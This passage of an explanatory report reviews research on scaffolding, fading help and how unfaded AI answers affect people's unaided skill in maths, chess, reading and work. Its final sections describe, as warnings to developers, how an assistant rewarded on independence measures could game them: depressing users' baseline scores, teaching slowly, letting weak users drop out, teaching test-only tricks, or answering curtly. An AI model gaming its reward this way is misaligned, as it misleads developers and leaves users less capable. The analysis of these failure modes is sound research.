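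In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed a similar argument about physical skills, which became known as the guidance hypothesis. Someone learning to putt a golf ball can feel the swing and see where the ball goes, and a coach can add comments. According to the hypothesis, the comments guide the learner toward the right movement, so practice goes well. But if they follow every attempt, the learner comes to rely on them and pays less attention to how the movement feels, so performance drops when the coach leaves.

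Winstein and Schmidt tested faded feedback in 1990. People practiced moving a lever in a set pattern. One group learned how accurate they had been after every attempt. A second group got this information after only half of the attempts, often at first and less often later. A day later, without any feedback, the second group reproduced the pattern more accurately than the first.

This comparison is closer to the AI case than most of the classroom experiments are, because one group had help on every attempt up to the test. The office worker has the same problem as the lever group. She can check a formula herself by looking at which rows it searches, but she has no reason to practice this if the assistant always checks it for her.

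Later work showed that the hypothesis doesn't hold for every task. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner found in 1998 that people learning slalom movements on a ski simulator did better later if they had received feedback on every attempt rather than on half. One possible reason is that a complex movement takes much longer to learn, so the learners who got less feedback still needed the information. That would fit with the expertise reversal effect. The result also means that a tutor can't assume less feedback is better just because it helped people learn to move a lever.

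### Studies that complicate the case for fading

If scaffolding works because help is adapted to the learner, teachers who adapt it more closely should get better results. Van de Pol and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 30 teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15, who worked in small groups on a project about the European Union.

When groups worked alone for long periods between the teacher's visits, closely adapted help was associated with higher achievement, after controlling for students' effort. When the teacher visited often, it was associated with lower achievement than less well-adapted help, perhaps because students didn't have time to use one piece of help before the next arrived.

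A chat assistant can respond after every message, which is more like the second situation. If the finding carries over, an assistant could choose each hint well and still do harm by offering the next one too soon. It may well not carry over, though, because the students were working in groups with a human teacher.

The largest body of evidence raises doubts about whether fading helps. In 2017, Brian Belland and colleagues combined 144 experiments on computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. On average, students with scaffolding scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than students without it. The benefit was about the same whether the software changed its help over time or kept it constant. It also made no clear difference whether the software based those changes on the student's performance or on something else.

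This result is awkward for the view that help must fade to count as scaffolding, but it isn't a direct test of fading. The meta-analysis compares programs that fade their help with programs that don't, and these also differ in subject, students, length and type of test. Any of those differences could hide a benefit of fading. To isolate that benefit, researchers would have to give the same lesson to two randomly assigned groups and fade the help for only one. The meta-analysis does show that any benefit of fading isn't large enough to stand out despite the other differences between programs.

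### Learners who misuse hints or don't ask for them

Many tutoring programs leave some of the fading to the student, who can stop asking for hints. This works if students ask when they are stuck and try on their own when they aren't, but often they do neither.

*Towards Tutoring Metacognition* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues) cites a study in which 30% of students' actions were "hint abuse", meaning repeated requests for help made too quickly for the students to have read the hints. Some students guessed instead of asking for help, believing that an error was better than a hint or that only weak people ask for help.

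Estimates of how often students seek help unproductively vary with the definition. Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints*, mention an analysis that classed 72% of students' actions as unproductive help-seeking. Roll and colleagues classed 17% of actions as help-seeking errors in one of their own studies, where students who made more of these errors improved less between the first and last test (a correlation of −0.42).

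Roll and colleagues built a program called the Help Tutor to teach students to use hints properly, which could plausibly help them learn. It tracked how students used the geometry tutor and sent them a message when they skipped through hints or kept guessing. They tried it in two classroom studies, with 60 and 84 students. In the second, they added a lesson on asking for help and exercises in judging one's own knowledge.

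Students who used the Help Tutor developed better habits. In the month after one part of the second study, when the Help Tutor was switched off, they spent 12 seconds on a hint before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds for other students. But they didn't learn more geometry in either study. Roll and colleagues suggest that poor motivation may have caused both the hint abuse and the weak learning, in which case correcting the hint abuse wouldn't improve learning. Students may also have looked at the hints for longer without thinking harder about them.

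An assistant that made users wait before seeing an answer could have the same problem. Its records would show users spending longer on each hint, which looks like progress, even though they had become no better at working alone.

Another option is to take the decision away from the student. Razzaq and Heffernan compared hints that appeared automatically after each error with hints that students had to request. They tested 72 eighth-graders on two algebra topics, and 61 of them completed both versions. Scores rose by 14 percentage points with hints on request and by 4 with automatic hints, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The students who asked for the most hints benefited most from being able to choose.

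So asking for help often isn't always abuse, as the girl in the QUADRATIC study also showed. But the experiment lasted only one class period, and the students were already used to requesting hints, so automatic hints may have confused them. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.74, so the real advantage could be close to zero.

### Less help for abler learners, but no proven schedule

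Researchers have good evidence that people need less help as they become more capable. The apprentices stopped needing worked examples as they gained experience, and the fifth-graders remembered more after a week if they had solved problems themselves. A tutor who gives an experienced learner the same full solution as a beginner probably wastes the learner's time and may hinder their learning.

The evidence for any particular schedule is much weaker. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier removed the last step first in one experiment and the first step first in the other, but they also changed the students and the subject, so they couldn't tell which order was better. The adaptive geometry tutor did well with its hand-picked thresholds, but the experiments didn't test any others. These experiments don't show whether the office worker should get her first hint in the second week or the fourth. To find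 out, a developer would have to try different schedules and test what users can do without the assistant.

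## What happens to people's own performance when AI help is never faded?

People who get finished answers from an AI assistant often do worse once it is gone than people who never had it. Randomized trials have found this in mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. The size of the loss varies a lot, and in some trials people did better on their own after using AI. In all of these trials, the assistant stayed equally available until the researchers took it away, so none of them tested fading.

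### Removing the assistant without warning

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half of them had a GPT-5 chat assistant beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. After the 12th problem, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the last three alone.

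Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a measure of persistence, separate from ability.

The second experiment used fractions again, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. The table gives the average share of the last three problems that people solved or skipped.

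| | Had AI before the test | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First fraction experiment: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second fraction experiment: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second fraction experiment: skipped | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment: solved | 76% | 89% |
| Reading experiment: skipped | 8% | 1% |

The assistant probably did less harm than the 17-point gap in the first experiment suggests. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the assistant's answers. Together with a separate attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. Weaker participants were therefore more likely to remain in the AI group than in the control group, which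 would have produced a gap even if the assistant had done no harm.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups lost similar shares, 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar with solutions to the three easy problems, which disappeared when the assistant was removed, so that both groups saw the screen change. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant, while the 3-point gap in skipping was not.

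The reading experiment also excluded people based on a pretest. Its final sample was smaller, at 168 people, but both gaps were significant.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Someone who has just seen problems solved in seconds may find ordinary effort slow and tiring by comparison. People who hand over the hard parts also never find out that they could have managed them. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

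The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so we don't know whether the loss would disappear by the next day or grow over months of use. The sudden end of the help may also have contributed. People went from complete answers on one problem to no help on the next, and some may have skipped problems out of annoyance. A third group whose help shrank over the first 12 problems would have shown how much the sudden change mattered.

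### Asking for answers or hints

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most said they had used it mainly to get answers, and the loss in performance came from these people.

| How people used the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
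| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose whether to ask for hints or answers, and those who wanted answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The groups' scores on the three easy problems didn't differ significantly, but three easy problems are a weak test for such differences.

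Some of the difference in scores between people who used the assistant and people who ignored it came from who chose to use it. Those who ignored it worked without AI, as the control group did, but they solved 89% of the test problems while the control group solved 77%. Since the two original groups were alike on average, the rest of the AI group would have solved about 75% if nobody had offered them an assistant, but they solved 68%. So the assistant does seem to have hurt the people who used it, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss came from asking for answers.

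Much of the research on how people use AI has the same problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review that sorts trials by what the researchers randomized, gives the example of Shen and Tamkin's trial with software developers learning a new programming library. According to another review, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), developers with AI averaged about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who engaged with the material kept more of their learning than those who delegated the work. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the AI, so the lower average is good evidence of harm. They didn't assign how developers used it, so the difference between engaging and delegating is only a correlation.

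### A guarded tutor in high-school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether the kind of help matters. It assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to one of three groups for mathematics practice. One group used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions meant to protect learning. The third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

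During practice, students using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. These percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 50 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41. Students who had used GPT Tutor showed little or no loss.

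Besides giving answers away, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and students copied its mistakes. Some of the damage may therefore have come from learning wrong methods, which would be less of a problem with today's far more accurate models. But Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct solutions, and people still did worse after using it. Accurate answers may also give people less reason to check the work.

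GPT Tutor's safeguards kept students from doing worse on the exam, but didn't help them do better. Its students did more than twice as well as the control group during practice and about the same on the exam, so they were still dependent by the earlier definition.

There is weak evidence that guided use of AI can improve people's own performance. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes a university statistics course in which students who used a language model in a guided way scored 23 points higher on one quiz taken without help than students who didn't use one (confidence interval 5 to 39). Their practice scores showed no consistent advantage. However, the study grouped students by how they used the model, so the guided group may have had better students to begin with. The 14-point difference on the final exam could have been due to chance.

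### Help on request in a chess course

Most users of a chat assistant decide for themselves when to ask for help. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested how this choice affects learning over 12 weeks, with more than 200 students from chess clubs. All the students practiced on a platform that gave automatic tips at important moments in a game. Half, chosen at random, could also press a button for more help whenever they liked, including a tip that revealed the best next move.

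On tests without help, the students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers. Students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by week 12. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves, and that the gap between the groups remained in tests several weeks after the course.

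The students took more help each week, the reverse of fading, even though they were getting better at chess and should have needed less. They also knew how the help was affecting them. One told the researchers that the help button wouldn't help them win games against people later on.

At first, the students with the button played better in training, so the early games alone made the worse method look better. The others improved steadily and eventually caught up, despite getting less help.

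Having the button also led students to play 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the games less satisfying. Some of the difference in learning may therefore come from playing less, and the published summaries don't separate the two effects. The button reduced learning less for more motivated students, but not for more skilled ones.

These results seem to conflict with Razzaq and Heffernan's finding in favor of hints on request, but their study lasted a single class period, which is too short for a habit to develop. It also compared two ways of getting the same hints, whereas the chess students with the button got extra help on top of the automatic tips.

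The harm came from asking for help with positions that were hard but within the student's reach. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. INSEAD Knowledge recommends limiting help on problems within reach and allowing it freely elsewhere, while Knowledge at Wharton suggests the opposite, giving help only on problems within reach. INSEAD Knowledge's advice fits the result better if "help" means revealing the move. A hint that leaves the student to find the move may well be most useful on the problems within reach.

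Every student in the trial had some AI help, so it can't show whether the button left students worse off than having no AI. Students with the button still improved by 30%. The trial also didn't test fading, because it compared automatic tips with the same tips plus a button.

### Telling people how they use help

A developer might prefer to keep the button and persuade people to press it less. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested two ways to do this in August 2026 with 704 people in the United Kingdom. Participants practiced on ten fraction problems, then took a six-problem test alone. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem, but it always gave the answer when explicitly asked.

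After each problem, one group got a short message describing how they had just used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The message also suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but it didn't include advice on how much help to ask for next time. For the office worker, the message might point out that she had asked for a finished formula and so hadn't practiced finding the fault.

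A second group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for nothing or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. A third group got both the messages and the points, a fourth had the assistant with neither, and a fifth had no AI.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the test |
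|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Messages | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Points for effort | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Messages and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The messages reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores. Across the two groups with messages, people solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% in the two assistant groups without them. The evidence is weak, because the result is significant only on a one-sided test. The messages also raised scores only to the level of the group without AI, much as GPT Tutor did.

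After asking for one full answer, people in the assistant-only group asked for the next one too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% in the message group. About the same number of people in both groups asked for at least one full answer, so the messages seem to have made a single request less likely to turn into a habit.

The points instead led people to use the assistant on fewer problems, but when they did use it, they still mostly asked for the full answer, and they did no better on the test. Roll and colleagues' Help Tutor had a similar outcome.

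The trial also provides evidence against the more worrying results. People who had only the assistant scored 3 points below people who had no AI, and the difference was not significant. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for an answer put people off, as fewer than 40% of this group ever asked for one. Participants also knew in advance that they would take the test alone, unlike Liu and colleagues' participants. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

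### Trials in which people did better afterwards

In other trials, people learned more with AI than without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a fixed amount of time, with or without AI. The students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on both tests, though by a smaller margin on the second.

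The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. As in the other trials, the researchers randomized access to the AI but not how students used it, so students who used it as a tutor may have differed in other ways. The overall gain doesn't have this problem because it compares students with and without access.

AI may have helped here because the tests covered the topic rather than essay writing. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. In contrast, people learn to work with fractions by doing problems. This fits the theory behind the LISP tutor, which separates learning facts from learning a skill. If an assistant wrote the worker's sales report, she could have more time to read about the market but learn nothing about lookup formulas.

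An experiment on cancer diagnosis is harder to explain this way, because judging scans is also a skill. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), more AI help led to better independent performance. People who had full AI help on the first 15 cases and then lost it judged 87.7% of the later cases correctly, compared with 77.8% for people who never had AI. A group with reduced help, which marked the suspicious spot and estimated how likely it was to be malignant, scored 82.4%.

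One explanation is that the AI's output worked like worked examples. Someone who doesn't know what to look for may learn little from seeing another unmarked scan, but a marked scan shows where the spot is and how dangerous it looks. Beginners in the earlier research on worked examples also learned more from complete solutions. So stopping help suddenly doesn't always leave people worse off, and the effect probably depends on what they were doing while they had it.

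### Skill at work

At work, people use an assistant for months, have reasons to do their jobs well, and sometimes lose access to the assistant by accident. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested responses, which agents could follow or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

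The software occasionally failed, and the agents had to work alone. During these outages, they were less productive than with the assistant but still more productive than before the company introduced it, which suggests that they had learned from it. Their position was similar to that of the worker who had a human tutor for five weeks.

The outages show how agents perform on their own in ordinary work, which is rarely observed, but they were not part of a trial. New agents also improve by doing the job, and researchers have to separate that improvement from what they learned from the assistant. The work also involves more thought than copying the answer to a fraction problem, because an agent reads a suggestion, decides whether it suits the customer and sees how the customer responds.

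A randomized work task gave a more modest result. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants with less education who had used AI did slightly better on questions they answered without it afterwards. But these questions came straight after the task and were about the same problem, so the paper calls the effect "carry over" rather than learning.

Evidence from medicine points the other way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When these doctors later worked without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in the meantime.

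The doctors already had the skill they may have lost, while most of the support agents who gained were still learning theirs. The agents therefore had more room to improve, which could explain the difference, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

### Two tutoring studies with opposite results

In October 2026, Jing Liu, a University of Maryland researcher who had no part in the fraction experiments, released two studies of AI tutoring at the same time. The education reporter Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu wanted to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad.

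The first study followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona whose schools offered a math practice site called Goblins. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor gave step-by-step help. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. The study could not establish whether the site caused the difference or whether students who keep up with extra practice tend to do better anyway.

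The second was a randomized trial at the university itself in fall 2025. Fifteen of 30 professors added an AI assistant to their courses that answered questions from the course materials. According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, students in those courses got lower final grades and were much less active on the course website. The losses were larger for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

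Randomized trials are normally stronger evidence, but this one mainly shows the effect of adding an assistant to a course and provides little evidence about how using one affects a person's skill. Grades were also lower among students who had access to the assistant but never used it, and those students can't have lost skill by handing their work to it. They may have put off studying because they knew it was available, or professors may have changed how they taught. With only 30 professors, a few unusual classes in one group could also have affected the results.

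The Goblins students got help with problems a teacher had picked, while the Maryland students had an assistant they could ask anything about the course. A school trial in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of structure matters. One version of the practice software made students keep going until they got three problems in a row right. That rule alone didn't improve results on a later test. Combining it with AI help produced the most promising results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the students had practiced.

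### No trial has faded AI help over weeks

There seems to be no published trial in which an AI assistant gradually reduced its help over several weeks and researchers then tested people without it. The main experiments compared AI with no AI, or one kind of help with another. The table shows how each experiment ended the help.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | How the help ended | When the unaided test came |
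|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answers on demand, no AI | Suddenly, without warning | Immediately |
| Bastani and colleagues | Unrestricted chatbot, guarded tutor, no AI | No access in the exam | After practice |
| Chess study | Automatic tips, with or without a help button | No help in the tests | After 12 weeks, and again weeks later |
| Maier and colleagues | Assistant with messages, points, both or neither; no AI | After ten problems, with notice | Immediately |
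| Contractor and Reyes | AI, no AI | No access in the tests | Immediately, and a week later |
| *Tool and Trainer?* | Full help, reduced help, no AI | After 15 cases | On the next cases |

*LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace training system that comes a little closer. Learners can get AI help with a project until they start an independent attempt, when the system limits what they can ask for. This is a single cut-off, and the system applies it without first estimating what the learner can do. The paper says that this is not a validated method of fading. Its tests checked that the software sent the right instructions to the language model, but didn't measure what learners gained.

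Hou and colleagues' programming tutor adjusted its help to each learner, but only within a session. A trial of fading would have to combine such adjustment with the unaided tests in the table. It would need comparison groups that always get full answers, get no AI help, or get light hints throughout. The hint group is needed because fading also reduces the total amount of help. If the fading group beat the full-answer group but only matched the hint group, giving less help would be enough, without reducing it step by step.

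## How can a user's independent performance be measured, and how could the measure be gamed?

The most direct way to find out what the office worker can do alone is to have her fix some broken formulas with the assistant switched off. That interrupts her work, so a developer might prefer information the assistant already has, such as the quality of her finished reports, what she types in the chat and how often she asks for help. Researchers have checked how well some of these signs predict unaided performance.

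A measure that predicts users' independence well in a study can still fail as a reward. People in a study usually have no reason to inflate the measure, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises it. For example, if a developer rewarded an assistant when users asked for less help, and curt replies drove users away, training would make the assistant more curt even if users learned nothing. The assistant would then be gaming the measure, possibly without intending to, by raising it without making users more independent.

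### Unaided tests

A good unaided test uses near-transfer problems, so that the worker can't pass by remembering last week's formula. The developer also has to decide when to give the test. Testing straight after a chat is easy to arrange, but it can miss differences that appear only later, as it did with the fifth-graders who solved practice problems. A delayed test measures lasting skill better, but fewer people will take it, and some will have learned the skill elsewhere by then.

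A single test doesn't show how much someone has improved, so researchers often give one before the teaching and one after it. They can then calculate the normalized learning gain, which is the rise in the score as a share of the rise that was possible. With scores from 0 to 1, the formula is:

Gain = (final score − first score) / (1 − first score)

If the worker repairs 4 of 10 broken formulas on the first test and 7 of 10 on the last, her score rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The largest possible rise was 0.60, so her gain is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

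*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) used this measure to compare 62 introductory physics courses, which had 6,542 students in total. The measure suits such comparisons because a class that starts at 0.80 has much less room to improve than one that starts at 0.40.

The formula can give odd results for individuals. Someone who slips from 0.90 to 0.80 has a gain of −1, and a perfect first score makes the formula divide by zero. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of AI learning partners for physics students, points out that researchers therefore tend to calculate the gain for whole classes.

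The formula also puts different values on the same improvement. A rise of 0.10 counts as a gain of 0.125 for someone who starts at 0.20 and 0.50 for someone who starts at 0.80. An assistant rewarded for each user's gain would get the most reward for helping people who already knew nearly everything. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined the scores of 4,551 students and concluded that the measure favors groups with high starting scores. The evidence is mixed, though. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, cite one analysis that found the same tendency and a later one that found no link between starting scores and gains.

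### Raising the gain without raising ability

The simplest way to game this measure is to lower the first score. If the worker repairs only 2 of 10 formulas on the first test and still repairs 7 on the last, her gain is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 instead of 0.50, though she finishes no more capable. The assistant could cause this without misleading her, by handing over finished formulas until the first test, so that she got no practice, and only then starting to teach. If it controlled the first test, it could also schedule it for a busy Monday morning or choose unusually hard problems.

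Schools judged by their pupils' progress face a similar temptation. England planned to hold primary schools to account for how far children advanced after a test at age four or five. The Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) randomly divided 153 schools into two groups, telling one that the test was for accountability and the other that it was only for teaching. Pupils in the accountability group scored 4.2% lower on average. Because pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores, the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that schools held scores down. But according to the newspaper Schools Week, 27% of schools asked about the new test said they would definitely hold it earlier than their previous entry assessments, which would leave more room for progress.

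Firmer evidence comes from North Carolina, where staff earned bonuses if their students beat targets based on the students' own earlier scores. A good fifth-grade result made the sixth-grade target harder to reach, which only mattered to schools that taught both grades. *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2014) estimates that fifth-graders scored 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation higher in schools that ended with fifth grade than in schools that continued to eighth. Teachers in the schools that continued seem to have held back some effort. The effect is small, but these teachers presumably also cared about their students, which would have limited it.

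An assistant would have a similar incentive if each month's score became the baseline for the next. Suppose it could take a user from 0.40 to 0.85 in one month, for a gain of 0.75. If it instead took her to 0.70 in the first month and 0.85 in the second, it would earn 0.50 each month, so teaching more slowly would raise its total reward to 1.00.

The average gain also rises if the weakest users leave before the final test. Imagine ten users who all start at 0.40. Five reach 0.80 and five don't improve, so the average final score is 0.60 and the gain is 0.33. If the five who didn't improve leave, the gain rises to 0.67. McKagan and colleagues report the same criticism of the measure from colleges where up to half the students drop a course. Uneven dropout may also have inflated the gap in the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues.

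Finally, an assistant can teach a trick that works only on the test. If every broken formula on the test lacks dollar signs, the worker can score 10 out of 10 by adding them to every cell reference. In her real report, doing the same would also freeze the reference to the product she is looking up, so every row would wrongly show the result for the first product.

### Estimating ability from assisted work

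Instead of testing the worker, a developer could estimate what she can do alone from what she produces with help. Knowledge tracing already infers students' ability from their answers when they work mostly alone, but it fails when an assistant supplies those answers. The logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues shows that the error can be large even when people get only limited help.

The study had 124 people solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI in the middle phase. The other two could ask a simulated assistant for the position of one randomly chosen object, and its answer was always correct. Participants earned a point for each solved puzzle and lost points for each request, 0.10 in one group and 0.18 in the other.

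Wu and colleagues measured performance as correctly placed objects per minute. In the last phase, people who had asked the AI for help averaged 3.42, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People partly chose their own group, because 33 of the 82 with access to the AI never used it, and those 33 may have been better at puzzles or keener to learn.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's final rate from their rate in the middle phase. For people who had used AI, the prediction was too high by 0.22 objects a minute on average, or about 6% of their actual rate. For everyone else, it was too low by 0.15. The help in this study revealed one position at a time, and people lost points for using it. A chat assistant that solved the whole puzzle without a penalty would make the middle phase far less informative.

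Comparing people by their randomly assigned group avoids self-selection. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is what one would expect if help displaced practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between no AI and cheap help passes only a lenient one-sided test.

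An assistant rewarded for assisted performance could raise its score by doing more of the work. Wu and colleagues identify a better predictor, solo share, which is the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. People with a higher solo share improved more. In the researchers' model, one more minute alone out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true link could be close to zero, and the researchers did not assign people to spend longer on their own.

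Solo share would also make a bad reward, because it can be higher when the assistant teaches the user less. Suppose the office worker spends 60 seconds on a formula before asking for help. If the assistant gives her a hint that takes another 60 seconds to use, her solo share is 50%. If it gives her the finished formula and she pastes it in within five seconds, her solo share is 92%.

### Judging from the conversation

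The conversation itself may contain better evidence. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, from October 2026, looked for it in two experiments with board-game puzzles. In the first, 139 people played the end of a game of Connect Four with a chat assistant and then a similar one alone. The second used Othello, in which players try to finish with more discs on the board than their opponent. In that experiment, 111 people played one puzzle with an assistant and then two alone, while another 100 played all three without AI.

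The assistant ran on GPT-5.5, and the researchers gave it the best next move every time, so its answers varied more in form than in quality. It acted as a coach but would name the move if asked. The researchers used a panel of language models to label each message by type. "Should I block the diagonal, or would that open the corner?" would count as thinking aloud, and "What should I do now?" as asking for the solution.

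The table shows the rank correlation between the share of each kind of message and people's Othello scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

| What the user did more often | Score with the assistant | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asked for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked for the solution tended to play better with the assistant and worse afterwards without it. Assisted and unassisted scores were negatively correlated (−0.31), so a developer who used assisted scores to measure ability would have tended to give higher ranks to players who did worse alone.

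The assistant's replies showed a similar pattern. People did better alone if the assistant had more often described the position on the board (+0.23), and worse if it had more often named the best move (−0.24). The researchers consider both comparisons exploratory because they hadn't planned them in advance.

The study didn't assign anyone to think aloud, so it gives weak grounds for rewarding an assistant for getting people to think aloud or for explaining more. People who thought aloud may have been paying closer attention to the game, and they might have played just as well later if they had kept quiet. The link between thinking aloud and later performance remained after the researchers adjusted for each player's first unaided move, confidence and self-rated skill. But they admit that these measures barely predicted performance even among people who had no AI.

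The correlation between thinking aloud and playing well alone is also too weak for thinking aloud to replace a test. At 0.36, it accounts for about 13% of the variation in people's ranks, so many people played better or worse alone than their thinking aloud would suggest.

Training would probably weaken the link further. An assistant could ask "What do you think?" before every answer, and the office worker would soon learn to type "maybe the range?" to get her formula. The log would show her thinking aloud each week. Some people in the Othello experiment already wrote messages like this, naming a square and asking if it was any good. The researchers counted these messages as thinking aloud, but the odds of the assistant naming the best move in reply were nearly seven times as high as for other messages in that category.

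Rewarding explanations has the same weakness, because one reply can both describe the problem and solve it. An assistant could add two sentences about cell references above the finished formula, and the worker could skip them.

The labels could also be gamed. On a sample of 150 messages, the language models' labels for thinking aloud agreed only moderately well with a human's. That is good enough to find an average pattern across a hundred people, but training would reward any wording that the models mislabeled in the assistant's favor.

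Asking users whether they have improved is no safer. After playing alone, people who had used the assistant rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 for those who had never had it, although the two groups' actual scores were almost the same. One of the players who did best alone had called the assistant unhelpful because it kept saying what to think about instead of which move to make, so rewarding the assistant for user satisfaction would have trained it to name the move.

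### Counting requests for help

Requests for help are even easier to count, and they should fall if fading works. If the worker asks about lookup formulas five times in January and never in March, she may have learned to fix them. But the assistant's records would look the same if she had become frustrated and given up, switched to another assistant, or stopped needing lookup formulas in her job.

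More requests don't reliably mean less learning either. The chess students with a help button asked for more help as the course went on, yet kept improving. After controlling for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found no relationship between how many requests people made and how much their ability changed.

An assistant rewarded for fewer requests could respond slowly or vaguely. It could also answer so fully that the worker had nothing left to ask, or even write a small program that repairs the formula every Monday. Her requests would then drop to zero while she learned nothing about cell references. She might be delighted, but a developer would be wrong to read the falling count as growing skill.

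### An independent attempt in workplace training

A more promising approach is to build unaided attempts into the work. The web application in *LearnAdapt Praxis* does this for adults learning to design AI-supported services at work. The learner first writes a response to a workplace problem, which the application locks before any coaching begins. The learner then studies course material, writes a plan with an AI coach available, and records how they tested it.

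At the end, the learner responds to a new scenario alone. The application switches off the coach, hides the learner's earlier work and blocks them from exporting it. The learner can submit the response once it is long enough and they confirm that they worked alone. A human facilitator then rates it.

This gives a developer a first attempt that the coach couldn't have influenced and a final attempt on a different problem, both of which an independence measure needs. Locking the first attempt makes it harder to lower the baseline, but a learner who knew that only progress counted could still write a careless first response.

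The developer tested the application with 120 scripted runs, and all 3,990 checks passed. In every run, the application blocked coaching during the final attempt. No people took part, so nobody knows yet whether the scores measure how well users perform on their own.

The application also can't detect whether a learner has another chatbot open in the next window. The first and last scenarios may differ in difficulty, so a higher final rating could just mean that the last problem was easier. For this reason, the paper warns against treating the difference between the two ratings as a learning gain. It also includes no check of whether two facilitators would give the same response the same rating.

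### Obstacles in ordinary use

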